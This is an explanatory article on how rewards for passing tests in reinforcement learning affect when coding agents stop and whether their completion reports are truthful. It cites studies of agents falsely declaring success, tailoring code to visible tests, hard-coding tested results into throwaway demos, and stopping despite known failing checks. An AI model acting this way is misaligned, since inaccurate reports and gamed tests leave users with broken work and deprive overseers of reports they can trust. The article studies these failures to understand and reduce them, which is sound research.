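# How rewards for passing tests shape when coding agents say they are done

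## What a coding agent is paid for, and what "done" can mean

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can work through a programming task with many steps without a person approving each one. Companies and research groups often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This score is called the reward, and for software tasks it commonly depends on tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. Users complain that coding agents report success when their code does not work, and the reward may be part of the reason.

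In an invented but ordinary case, a user asks an agent to let customers of a web shop leave the postcode field empty. The agent changes the function that parses postcodes so that it returns no value for an empty field, adds a test for this case, and runs the project's unit tests, which check small pieces of the code in isolation. They all pass. The agent stops and writes, "Done. Empty postcodes now work and all tests pass." The user then runs the build, which turns the source code into a program that can be released. It fails because the code that prints shipping labels requires text, and the changed function may now return nothing.

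Tests can pass while the build fails, as here, because the two may check different things. Suppose the shop's programmers wrote it in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which they declare what type of value each function accepts and returns. A common way to test such code is to have a tool called Babel remove the declarations, then run what remains. Jest's *Getting Started*, the manual of a widely used test runner, warns that tests run this way do not check types, and that programmers who want type-checking must run the compiler separately or as part of the build. The label tests pass because they use ordinary postcodes. The compiler also checks the declarations, so it rejects the mismatch. *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a course page by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists build, tests and lint (an automatic check for style and common errors) as separate commands, all of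 which the agent should run before it reports a task complete.

Developers meet the same disappointment in real sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied logged conversations between developers and agents. In one, an agent reported a change meant to fix a display error, but the user reran the build, tried again and found it "broken still". In another, the agent pushed a fix for a failing compile check on Windows and made further repairs, but the user then said the check was "still failing in CI" (the server that automatically tests each change).

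### The loop and the tests

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from request to stop. The model receives the request and a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. It then works in a loop, in which it issues a command, the computer executes the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command based on everything so far. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented recipe for training coding agents, sorts these commands into navigating, editing and executing code. The loop ends when the agent issues a submit command, which is a voluntary stop, or when it uses up a budget of time, text or steps (150 turns in *SWE-Master*'s training). Trainers can also score whatever is in the repository when the budget runs out, which is called forced submission.

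In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), the submit command takes no arguments; it ends the run and carries no message. Agents in everyday use normally also close with a completion report, which tells the user what they did, checked and finished. A user who has delegated an afternoon's work may read little besides this report.

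A run can involve three kinds of test. Visible tests come with the project, and the agent can read and execute them. Self-written tests are those the agent adds during the run, such as the one for the empty postcode. Hidden tests are used for scoring, and the agent cannot inspect them while it works. A pass on a self-written test is only as reliable as the agent's understanding of the request, since a misreading will usually affect both the code and the test. Self-written tests can also be too demanding, and Song and colleagues found agents that never submitted their work for this reason.

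### From a merged change to a reward

Training needs thousands of tasks, each with a scoring script, and the history of open-source projects supplies them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a pipeline that builds these tasks from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. The pipeline takes a merged pull request linked to an issue (a bug report or feature request) and splits it into a fix patch, which changes the program, and a test patch, which changes its tests. It restores the repository to its condition before the fix, then builds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail with only the test patch applied and pass with both patches. If it gives the wrong result in either case, a separate agent repairs it.

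The agent gets a broken repository and a description of the problem, and an automatic check scores its patch. As Song and colleagues describe it, the patch must make every "fail-to-pass" test pass, which shows that it fixes the original bug, and keep every "pass-to-pass" test passing, which shows that it doesn't break what already worked. The reward is 1 if all of these tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fails one test in two hundred gets the same reward as an empty patch. This test-pass reward is a type of outcome-based reward, which trainers compute from the end state of a run. A process reward is instead given for individual steps, such as running the tests after an edit.

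If the postcode request were a training task, the agent's patch could well earn the full reward. The hidden tests would cover empty postcodes and the shop's older functions, but the broken build would not lower the reward unless one of those tests compiled the whole project. *The Verification Horizon* calls this a false positive, an incorrect solution that passes. There are also false negatives, where a correct solution fails, and some tasks give the agent almost no chance of passing. The Qwen team found task descriptions that refer to private Slack discussions, and tests that expect the output to repeat a typing error from the original fix. Golubev and colleagues kept only 7,249 of 21,336 available tasks after removing, among others, those whose tests required the agent to guess the name of a function and those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 repetitions.

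So the reward measures a proxy for what somebody wanted, and filtering makes the proxy more accurate but still imperfect. A model in training may also find ways to collect the reward without doing the intended task, such as fetching the original fix from the internet, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent in the postcode case properly attempted the task but the tests were incomplete, so this was not reward hacking.

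### Learning from ten attempts

A run can take dozens of steps, but it receives only one reward, a number given at the end. Group-based reinforcement learning compares that reward with the rewards from other runs at the same task. Golubev and colleagues let the current model attempt each task ten times. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

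If three of the ten runs pass, the average is 0.3. Each passing run then scores about +1.5 and each failing run about −0.65, ignoring a penalty that Golubev and colleagues add for very long runs. Training makes the text the model produced in the passing runs more likely and the text it produced in the failing runs less likely, in proportion to those scores. If all ten pass or all ten fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the program drops the group. Song and colleagues use a close variant with four runs per task and compare each run with the average of the other three.

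Two features of this procedure matter for when an agent says it is done. First, the program applies one score to every token (a word or word fragment) in a run. The command that found the bug, a pointless detour, the decision to stop and any closing message all get the same score, so a passing run reinforces its closing message whether or not the message was accurate. Second, training can strengthen a habit only if it occurs in some of the runs and is associated with passing. If the hidden tests never depend on the build, running it does not raise the agent's score. It is harder to say whether the procedure on balance favours early stopping or bold claims, because that depends on how many resources a further check uses and how often it turns a failing patch into a passing one.

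### Stop, state and report

In the postcode run, "Done" stood for three things at once: the agent had ended the run, the work was in a certain condition, and the agent had made a claim about that condition. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. When the agent stops is a separate matter, because it can stop too soon or too late whatever it writes afterwards.

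| Case | Stop | State of the work | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, no stop | Wrong: the budget runs out | Right | None |
| Timely stop on broken work | Right: voluntary and within budget | Wrong | Wrong if it claims success |
| Unfinished work, truthfully reported | Too early | Wrong | Right |
| Finished work, misdescribed | Right | Right | Wrong |

Early in the training of SWE-Master, about 20% of runs hit a limit without submitting anything and earned zero. When Song and colleagues scored the abandoned patches afterwards, 24.3% of them already solved the problem. They attribute the failure to submit mainly to underconfidence, with the agent stuck in a loop of redundant checks. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem by tracking what agents do between their first correct patch and when they stop. The extra steps include running existing tests, writing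 new test scripts and building the project. Some of this work may be useful, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and so can't be sure that its patch is correct, even when the researchers know it is.

Yang and colleagues document a timely stop on broken work where the tests were better than in the postcode case. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The code was fine and the tests were real, but the user did not have what they had asked for, and no amount of extra unit testing would have caught the mistake.

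*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found truthful reports of unfinished work when it compared the builders' final reports with the record of what happened. In this small sample, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, while all nine reports that lacked support in the record claimed completion. The last row of the table shows a less dramatic error, from another of Yang and colleagues' cases. An agent correctly created four new to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10.

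Whether the work counts as "right" in the middle column depends on the standard used. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a programmer's account of using small open models for real work, asks whether completing a coding task means producing a patch, getting it through type-checking, or showing that it does what the user requested. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used a stricter standard in a study of agents' pull requests. It counted a submission as complete only if maintainers could merge it as it stood, with the core function correct, adequate tests, proper documentation, clean formatting and typing, and no other serious flaw in the code. The postcode change passes its tests but does not meet METR's standard. A completion report should be judged against the user's request, including what any user would take for granted, such as a build that still runs.

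A premature victory declaration is a completion report that claims success when the work has not succeeded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, gives an example. A developer asked an agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 items were in place and the whole chain was complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got a database error because a column was missing. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims, a broader class that includes these declarations, in 37% of the reports they sampled.

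### Two questions, and evidence that answers parts of them

Whether the test-pass reward causes false claims of success is a separate question from how the choice of reward affects when an agent stops. A different reward might stop an agent from checking its work endlessly but leave its reports as unreliable as before.

In the logs Tang and colleagues studied, inaccurate reports make up a growing share of the problems developers raise, while faulty code makes up a shrinking share. One explanation they offer is that rewards favour correct code and completion-oriented answers because honest reporting is harder to measure. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data. The logs contain no information about how the models were trained, and in 48% of the episodes of inaccurate reporting, the cause could not be inferred from the conversation. Records of real use also leave out problems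 that users fixed without mentioning them or never noticed.

Other kinds of evidence have different gaps. Analysing incentives can show which behaviour a reward favours, but a model may never discover that behaviour, or may have learned it elsewhere, for instance from human text and example runs used before reinforcement learning. Training experiments come closest to showing causes, because researchers can change the reward and hold the rest fixed. However, Golubev's and Song's agents submit a patch, and the scoring ignores anything they might say about it. Benchmarks can compare passing tests with working software across many finished models, but the researchers running them usually can't see the rewards used in training. Although developers know their own rewards, they choose what to publish and tend to change many things between models. Trials of remedies show what reduces false claims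 but don't establish what causes them, since an instruction to run the build before reporting might help whatever caused the agent to skip it.

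## What the incentives predict

Rewarding an agent for passing tests should discourage it from submitting a broken build. If the code does not compile, or a Python file has a syntax error, the hidden tests that depend on it cannot run, so an agent that leaves out one bracket in a file the tests load loses the whole reward. If this is right, reinforcement learning on tests should make broken builds rarer, and the users' complaints must have another cause.

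The objection holds for every failure that the hidden tests detect. It leaves out the failures they miss, and it concerns the code, while many of the complaints concern what the agent said about the code. False claims of success can survive training through five gaps:

- The hidden tests may not exercise the build that the user runs.
- The reward does not depend on the completion report.
- An honest admission of failure earns the same zero as a false claim of success.
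- If a person or a language model grades the report, the grade may rise with the agent's confidence whether or not the claim is true.
- The agent can see some of the tests and writes others itself.

### Failures the tests miss

As in the postcode example, a patch that breaks the build can earn the full reward if no hidden test compiles the project. The agent then has a slight reason to skip running the build if extra steps reduce the reward at all.

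The gap between the tests and the request can be much larger. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports experiments where agents had to deliver a software library. Agents that could consult the scoring tests while they worked passed them by writing the tested results directly into a throwaway demo, and left the library unused or missing. Agents without that access built too little of the library. Whatever the score, neither result would be much use to someone who wanted to import the library into another program.

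An agent that has no access to the hidden tests has to rely on the visible tests and its own. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, found that agents typically stop once either the visible tests or their own pass. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every visible test but incorrectly sized floats, the page elements that text flows around. Only two visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden ones. A reward based on the hidden tests would penalize this error, but only after the agent had stopped and reported.

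Agents can also tailor their code to the visible tests. *The Verification Horizon* found signs of this in 30% of a Qwen model's runs on training tasks. Those runs passed the final scoring less often than the average run (51.6% against 60.0%), which suggests that the reward did not favour tailoring. The comparison is rough, since agents may tailor their code mainly on hard tasks.

### Four runs at one task

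Suppose a model attempts the same task four times, and the trainer compares each run with the other three, as Song and colleagues do. A run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and it determines how much more or less likely training makes the run's text. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied this "leave-one-out" method to language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving out the run's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the average then doesn't depend on what the run did.

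One run passes and earns 1, and the other three earn 0. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The passing run's advantage is therefore 1 − 0 = +1. For each failing run, the other rewards are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3, so its advantage is −1/3. The passing run ends with a true report of success, two failing runs end with false ones, and the last ends with a report that the bug remains. The two right-hand columns of the table show the effect of a judge that adds 0.3 to the reward for any claim of success, which is discussed below.

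| Run | Report | Test-pass reward | Advantage | Reward with judge | Advantage with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes | Claims success | 1 | +1 | 1.3 | +1.10 |
| B: fails | Claims success | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 | −0.23 |
| C: fails | Claims success | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 | −0.23 |
| D: fails | Admits failure | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.63 |

When the only reward is for passing tests, training penalizes the honest failure exactly as much as the two false claims. All three runs fail and receive the same reward, so any formula that uses only the reward treats them the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Golubev and colleagues do, would change the size of the penalties but keep them equal.

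This does not mean that the reward teaches lying, because the agent writes its report after the patch is finished, when the wording can no longer change the reward. If many runs produce the same failed patch, and some then claim success while others admit failure, all of them get the same negative advantage. Training cannot make every report less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. On average, the updates to the report cancel out, and the share of reports that claim success stays the same. The same reasoning applies after a correct patch, where the advantage is positive.

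The pushes need not cancel within a single group. A crude tally of the table gives claims of success +1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = +1/3 and the admission −1/3. Another group could tilt the other way, for instance if the passing run ended with a needlessly modest report. Training can therefore shift the wording at random, and because the reward doesn't depend on the wording, it won't correct the shift. Many trainers used to add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Song and colleagues removed it so that the model could pursue the reward more aggressively, which means their objective also has no term keeping the model's reporting habits close to where they started.

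Those habits depend heavily on earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues trained their model to imitate example runs by other models, discarding every run that had earned zero reward. This is sensible for teaching repair, but if the runs end with a report, the model sees many reports of success and almost none of failure. Imitation also has no failing runs to counteract the push towards saying "all tests pass".

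The agent can then sign off in the same way on runs that only look successful, because a failing run in which its own tests passed gives it much the same evidence as a passing run. In a sample of 2,157 final reports, *Multi-step SWE* found that agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps, compared with 73% of passed ones. If half of all steps passed, such a report would raise the chance that a step was correct only from 50% to 58%. The rate of such reports ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. Test rewards alone can't easily explain that gap if both developers use them.

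Agents that were purely indifferent to accuracy could also understate their progress, but in *AgentSWE* every unsupported report claimed completion. Some of this would happen even with sincere agents, because an agent that stops when it believes the work is finished will mostly err by claiming too much. Sincere error cannot explain every case, though. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all citations resolved, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations.

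### A judge that reads the report

Trainers can make the agent's report affect its reward by having a reward model or a language model grade it. Whether this helps depends on what the grader scores highly. A reward model learns from human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which draws on earlier work.

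*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how language models judge agents' runs in customer service and everyday apps, not in coding. One test compared runs that ended in false success with runs that ended in honest failure. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and instructions, which means they consistently rated the honest failures as worse. Runs that used the vocabulary of honest failure received failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that used the vocabulary of success, whatever had happened.

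The 0.3 in the table is set to the size of that difference. With this value, the admission gets −0.63 and each false claim gets −0.23, so training discourages the honest run nearly three times as strongly as each dishonest one. The reward favours lying here, even though the tests still determine most of it.

### When stopping pays

The reward affects the decision to stop more directly than it affects the wording of the report, because further work can change the patch. If an agent can either submit now or keep checking, and its current work has probability p of passing the hidden tests, then submitting now has an expected reward of p.

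If the agent goes on, the chance of passing becomes p′. This is usually higher, because a check may uncover a bug, although a late edit can also do damage. There is a risk q that the agent exhausts its budget before it submits. In that case the trainer may pay nothing, or may force a submission and pay a share a of the normal reward. Extra work may also carry a cost penalty c. Continuing then pays, on average:

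p′ × [(1 − q) + a × q] − c

The term in brackets is the expected share of the reward that the agent keeps if its work is correct. It keeps all of the reward with probability 1 − q and the share a with probability q. Suppose p = 0.50, p′ = 0.60 and q = 0.3.

| Share paid on forced submission (a) | Cost (c) | Continuing pays | Stopping pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Stop |
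| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.50 | Stop |

In the first row, continuing adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing, which does not make up for a 30% risk of losing everything. For continuing to be worthwhile, the later chance p′ would have to exceed 0.71. If forced submissions earn half the reward, as in SWE-Master's training, p′ only has to exceed 0.59, so continuing becomes the better choice. A penalty of 2% of the reward then makes stopping better again, though the agent is equally able in all three cases.

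The chance p is the chance of passing the hidden tests, which may not check what the user cares about. Suppose the postcode patch has a 90% chance of passing hidden tests that do not cover the build. Running the build and repairing it leaves that chance at 90%. If continuing carries a 5% risk of exhausting the budget, and a forced submission earns no reward, the expected reward is 0.855 for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, so the rule favours stopping. The user needs a working build and would want the agent to go on.

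A process reward gives the agent more reason to delay submitting. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 0.01 each time the agent runs a test, whatever the result. In the last row of the table, two test runs are enough to raise the value of continuing from 0.49 to 0.51. The bonus can even make it worthwhile to run checks that cannot improve the work. If p′ stays at 0.50, continuing is worth 0.405 without bonuses and 0.505 with ten of them, so the agent earns more by running the same tests ten times than by submitting. Capping the total bonus would limit this, as would rewarding only the first test after an edit, though an agent could satisfy that second condition with trivial edits.

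The way training calculates updates can also favour long or short runs. Standard group-based training divides each run's update by the run's length. It therefore penalises each token in a failed run of 40,000 tokens half as much as each token in a failed run of 20,000. Among passing runs, it reinforces each token more strongly in the shorter ones. Song and colleagues divide by a fixed number instead, to avoid favouring brevity in correct runs and length in incorrect ones.

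Real agents follow the stopping rule loosely at best. In 26% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents gave the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3% of their reports on failed steps. When an agent knows a check is failing, its p is close to zero, so almost any chance of a repair should make continuing worthwhile. Perhaps these agents had no such chance, or their training penalized long runs in ways outsiders cannot see. The habit of stopping may also have come from something other than the reward.

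### When claiming success pays

The same method gives a rule for the report. Let a true claim of success pay b, let a false one cost k, and let an admission of doubt or failure pay 0. An agent whose work has a chance p of being correct earns on average p × b − (1 − p) × k by claiming success. This is above zero only when

p > k / (b + k)

With b = 1 and k = 3, the agent should claim success only if p exceeds 0.75. At p = 0.70, the average reward for a claim is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so an admission is better. Under the plain test-pass reward, b and k are both 0, and claims and admissions earn the same reward at any p. With the judge from the table, a claim earns 0.3 whether it is true or false, so claiming success earns the most even when the work has certainly failed.

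In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. They compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Because a guess might earn the point, a student who wants the highest expected score should never leave a blank. Of the ten evaluations they reviewed, only one gave even partial credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on real bug reports, was among the nine that gave none.

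Their argument applies better to the agent's patch than to its report on the patch. Handing in a doubtful patch beats handing in nothing, just as guessing on an exam beats leaving a blank. But a student must choose between answering and abstaining, while a coding agent can hand in the patch and also say that it is doubtful. All-or-nothing grading of the patch gives the agent no reason to hide or mention the doubt. The exam comparison applies to the report only if someone treats admitting doubt as a failure, as the judges above tended to do.

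Scores can also influence models without serving as a training reward. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, points out that developers use evaluation scores to select data, algorithms and designs. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors, so a developer who selects by accuracy would choose o4-mini.

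Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Their threshold for answering is L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. This is the claiming rule with b = 1, and a penalty of 3 again gives 0.75. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) When they told four leading models of late 2025 that scoring would be equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the rule does not help much if it overestimates its chance of being right.

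### Paying for a stated confidence

A trainer can instead ask the model how confident it is and score the reply with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability earns the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds such a rule to the usual all-or-nothing reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, and 0.20 if it states full confidence.

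This reward can be derived from the claiming rule. If b = 1 − t and k = t, a claim has a positive expected reward only when p is above t. Averaging the rule's reward over every threshold t from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues. Stating a confidence of 0.6 therefore amounts to claiming success at every threshold below 0.6 and declining at every threshold above it.

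Some scoring rules can give a model a higher score for failing on purpose and saying so than for an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues prove that their rule favours the answer most likely to be correct, and they warn that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can favour wrong answers. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns about 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0.

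In one of their experiments, they trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with the ordinary all-or-nothing reward, and asked for its confidence only afterwards. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.37 on average. Its confidence was no higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. These figures are consistent with a model that states nearly full confidence every time. On other sets of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after it. So a behavior that the reward doesn't score can still get worse during training, at least in question answering. Adding the confidence term to the reward cut the gap on the original kind of question to 0.03.

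The sizes of b and k matter as well as their ratio. In the four runs above, adding b = 0.1 and k = 0.3 to the test-pass reward gives advantages of +1.30 for the passing run, −0.57 for each false claim and −0.17 for the admission. With b = 1 and k = 3, the threshold is still 0.75, but the admission's advantage rises to +1.33. Because every token in a run receives the same advantage, training would then reinforce both the honest report and the failed repair before it.

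### Assumptions and testable predictions

These rules describe what would maximise the reward, but training may stop well short of that. They also depend on the agent having a usable estimate of p, which the negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' work put in doubt. And they predict behaviour in real use, where there is no reward, only if the behaviour rewarded in training carries over.

The argument that the reward neither favours nor penalises honesty also assumes that the agent finishes the patch before judging it. But an agent may write "everything is now complete" in its working notes and submit for that reason. The reward then does influence the claim, because the claim ends the run. It would favour early declarations if most patches were correct by that point, and discourage them if further checks would often have turned a failure into a pass.

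Several of the predictions are open to experiment:

- Paying for forced submissions should make runs longer, and a penalty on length should make them shorter.
- Bonuses for running tests should increase the number of test runs by more than the number of correct patches.
- If the hidden tests include the build, broken builds should become rarer. Among the runs that still fail, the share with false claims should change little.
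- A penalty for false claims should reduce them most where the agent's chance of success is low, and a higher ratio of k to b should make the agent claim success less readily.
- Two models that start with different reporting habits should keep much of that difference after training on the same test-pass reward.

The last prediction is the most direct check on indifference. If rewarding only passed tests made false claims more common regardless of the model's starting habits, the reward would have a larger effect than the four-run example allows.

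## Training experiments on when the agent stops

The few training experiments that report how runs end mostly found that rewarding agents for passing tests did not make them stop early. In two large projects, reinforcement learning made agents work longer before stopping, and in one of them the model at first often failed to stop at all. The clearest case of an agent learning to finish too early came from training it to imitate a version of itself that had received hints. None of the rewards in these experiments depended on a completion report, so the results are little evidence of whether agents describe their work truthfully.

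### Runs that never submit

In reinforcement learning for SWE-Master, Song and colleagues limited each run to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens or 90 minutes. At the start of training, these limits cut off 20% of runs, and 24.3% of those had already solved the task. Roughly one run in twenty (0.20 × 0.243 ≈ 0.049) was therefore correct but earned nothing.

Under the stopping rule, a model trained this way should learn to submit sooner, because it gets no reward if it runs out of budget. Instead, the average reward fell until training collapsed. Song and colleagues attribute this to the zero rewards, which gave the model no credit for useful work in runs it didn't submit. Training may have made the problem worse by penalising all the actions in a failed run together. If the agent repairs the bug and then tests the repair for another hundred turns without submitting, the update penalises the repair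 along with the testing and doesn't identify the missing submit command as the cause.

Their remedy was forced submission, with a reward that depends on how the run ended. The reward is r if the agent stops voluntarily and α × r if it hits a limit, where r is the test result (1 or 0) and α is 0.5.

| How the run ends | Reward for a correct patch | Reward for a wrong patch | Does the run update the model? |
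|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The run hits the time, turn or token limit | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The container (the isolated machine the agent works in) fails to start | 0 | 0 | No |

DeepSWE (2025) is a coding agent from the Agentica project and Together AI. According to Song and colleagues, its developers gave zero reward to runs that hit a limit and also left those runs out of training updates, which they recommended for stability.

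A group of four runs shows how the schemes differ. Suppose one agent submits a correct patch, one has a correct patch but hits the limit, and two submit wrong patches. With SWE-Master's method of comparing each run with the average of the other three, the advantages are:

| Run | Zero pay at the limit | DeepSWE's rule | Half pay at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, submitted | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
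| Correct, cut off | −0.33 | No update | +0.17 |
| Wrong, submitted (each of two) | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.50 |

With zero reward, training treats the correct but unsubmitted patch as a failure. DeepSWE's rule ignores it, and half reward reinforces it, though much less than the submitted patch. Half reward reinforces a correct cut-off run only if the other runs' average reward is less than 0.5. If all three had submitted correct patches, the cut-off run would get 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Half reward therefore discourages long searches on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

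When Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's rule on their own model, SWE-Master, the reward declined steadily and training collapsed. With their own scheme, the reward grew stably, but runs became longer, which slowed training somewhat. They attribute the conflict with DeepSWE's results to differences in starting point and tasks. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without prior imitation and used simpler tasks, while SWE-Master had already learned from long example runs on varied tasks. DeepSWE's rule also gives the agent no direct incentive to avoid the limit, which may do little harm if a model rarely reaches it but a lot if that happens in a fifth of its runs.

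This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the half reward, because it compares DeepSWE's rule with the complete SWE-Master scheme, which changes both the reward and which runs update the model. A cleaner test would keep every run in the update and vary only α, for example by setting it to 0, 0.5 and 1. The published evidence is training curves, with no repeated training runs to measure how much the curves vary by chance.

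### Run length before and after reinforcement learning

Under the new scheme, SWE-Master's average training reward rose from 0.35 and then levelled off, while the number of turns per run gradually increased. Song and colleagues also tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that people have confirmed to be solvable. The model trained only on example runs tended to submit earlier. After reinforcement learning, runs most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, just short of the 150-turn limit.

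Two details of the training may explain this peak. The agent earned its full reward only if it submitted before the limit, and after every turn it received a count of the turns remaining. An agent that responded to both would use most of its turns for checking and then submit near the end. Difficult tasks could also explain the peak, since the longest runs had the lowest success rates.

A second project found a larger increase. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to do tasks in a Linux terminal, such as tracing a defect through hundreds of commits and repairing it. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 such tasks. Both projects first trained their models to imitate example runs and then used reinforcement learning, so their stages can be compared.

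| Model and stage | Average turns per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master, original model | about 115 | 6.2% |
| SWE-Master, after imitation | 93.6 | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master, after reinforcement learning | 111.2 | 61.4% |
| T1, original model | 41.1 | 43.8% |
| T1, after imitation | 31.5 | 49.4% |
| T1, after reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 64.0% |

(The T1 turn counts need some caution. The standard test set-up in *T1* allows at most 60 turns, so an average of 94.4 must come from a more generous one. The discussion of failures mentions a ceiling of 500.)

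In both projects, imitation shortened the runs and reinforcement learning lengthened them. The choice of examples probably explains much of the shortening. For SWE-Master, Song and colleagues kept only successful runs of at most 100 turns, and most of the successful runs they collected had taken between 20 and 60. The model therefore learned from agents that had found an answer fairly quickly and then stopped. After reinforcement learning, its most common run length was longer than any example it had imitated.

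Some people complain that agents give up too soon. If training creates this habit, the selection of example runs is at least as likely a cause as the test-pass reward. The table doesn't show that the habit was harmful, though, because in both projects earlier stops came with more solved tasks.

It is less clear whether the extra turns after reinforcement learning were useful, because the model could solve almost as many issues with about 20 fewer. In a later stage, Song and colleagues gave SWE-Master a tool for jumping directly to a function's definition and trained it on more example runs that used the tool. The average number of turns fell from 111.2 to 91.7, while the share of issues solved fell only from 61.4% to 61.0%. They attribute the reduction in turns partly to the tool and partly to the extra training on example runs.

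T1's extra turns helped mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, where its success rate rose from 58% after imitation to 78% after reinforcement learning. On hard tasks, it rose only from 30% to 33%. On six tasks that T1 failed, it worked for 164 to 473 turns before time ran out, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. The comparison is rough because the two models had different limits on input and output. Yang and colleagues conclude that allowing more turns would not be enough to fix these failures, and that T1 needs better diagnosis and better decisions about when to stop.

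### Paying for each passed check

T1's reward may have contributed to its long runs. Each training task had a hidden script that reported each check's result separately, and the reward was the number of passed checks divided by 20. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a large task earned 0.5, and passing 2 of 4 on a small task earned 0.1. Yang and colleagues chose a fixed divisor because they had designed the harder tasks with more checks, each meant to represent a similar amount of work.

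Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, this one increased by 0.05 for each additional check passed, even if the agent could not meet all the requirements. The script also ran when an agent hit a limit, so the agent could receive a reward without submitting, and a late reward counted as much as an early one. These features should encourage the agent to keep working as long as another check might pass.

Run length roughly doubled during training, from 10.4 turns to about 20.7, and then flattened out. Yang and colleagues interpret the flattening as a sign that the agent used the extra turns to pass more checks rather than to pad its runs. In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, however, the number of turns kept growing. They tried to limit this by changing the reward, but with an additive length penalty the runs still grew past 50 turns without levelling off, contrary to the prediction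 that such a penalty would shorten them. *T1* attributes the growth to the incentive to pass more tests, and the final training of the large model used no length penalty.

An earlier attempt with an all-or-nothing reward performed worse, raising the original model from 43.8% to only 47.2%. That attempt also used different tasks and a different starting model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward.

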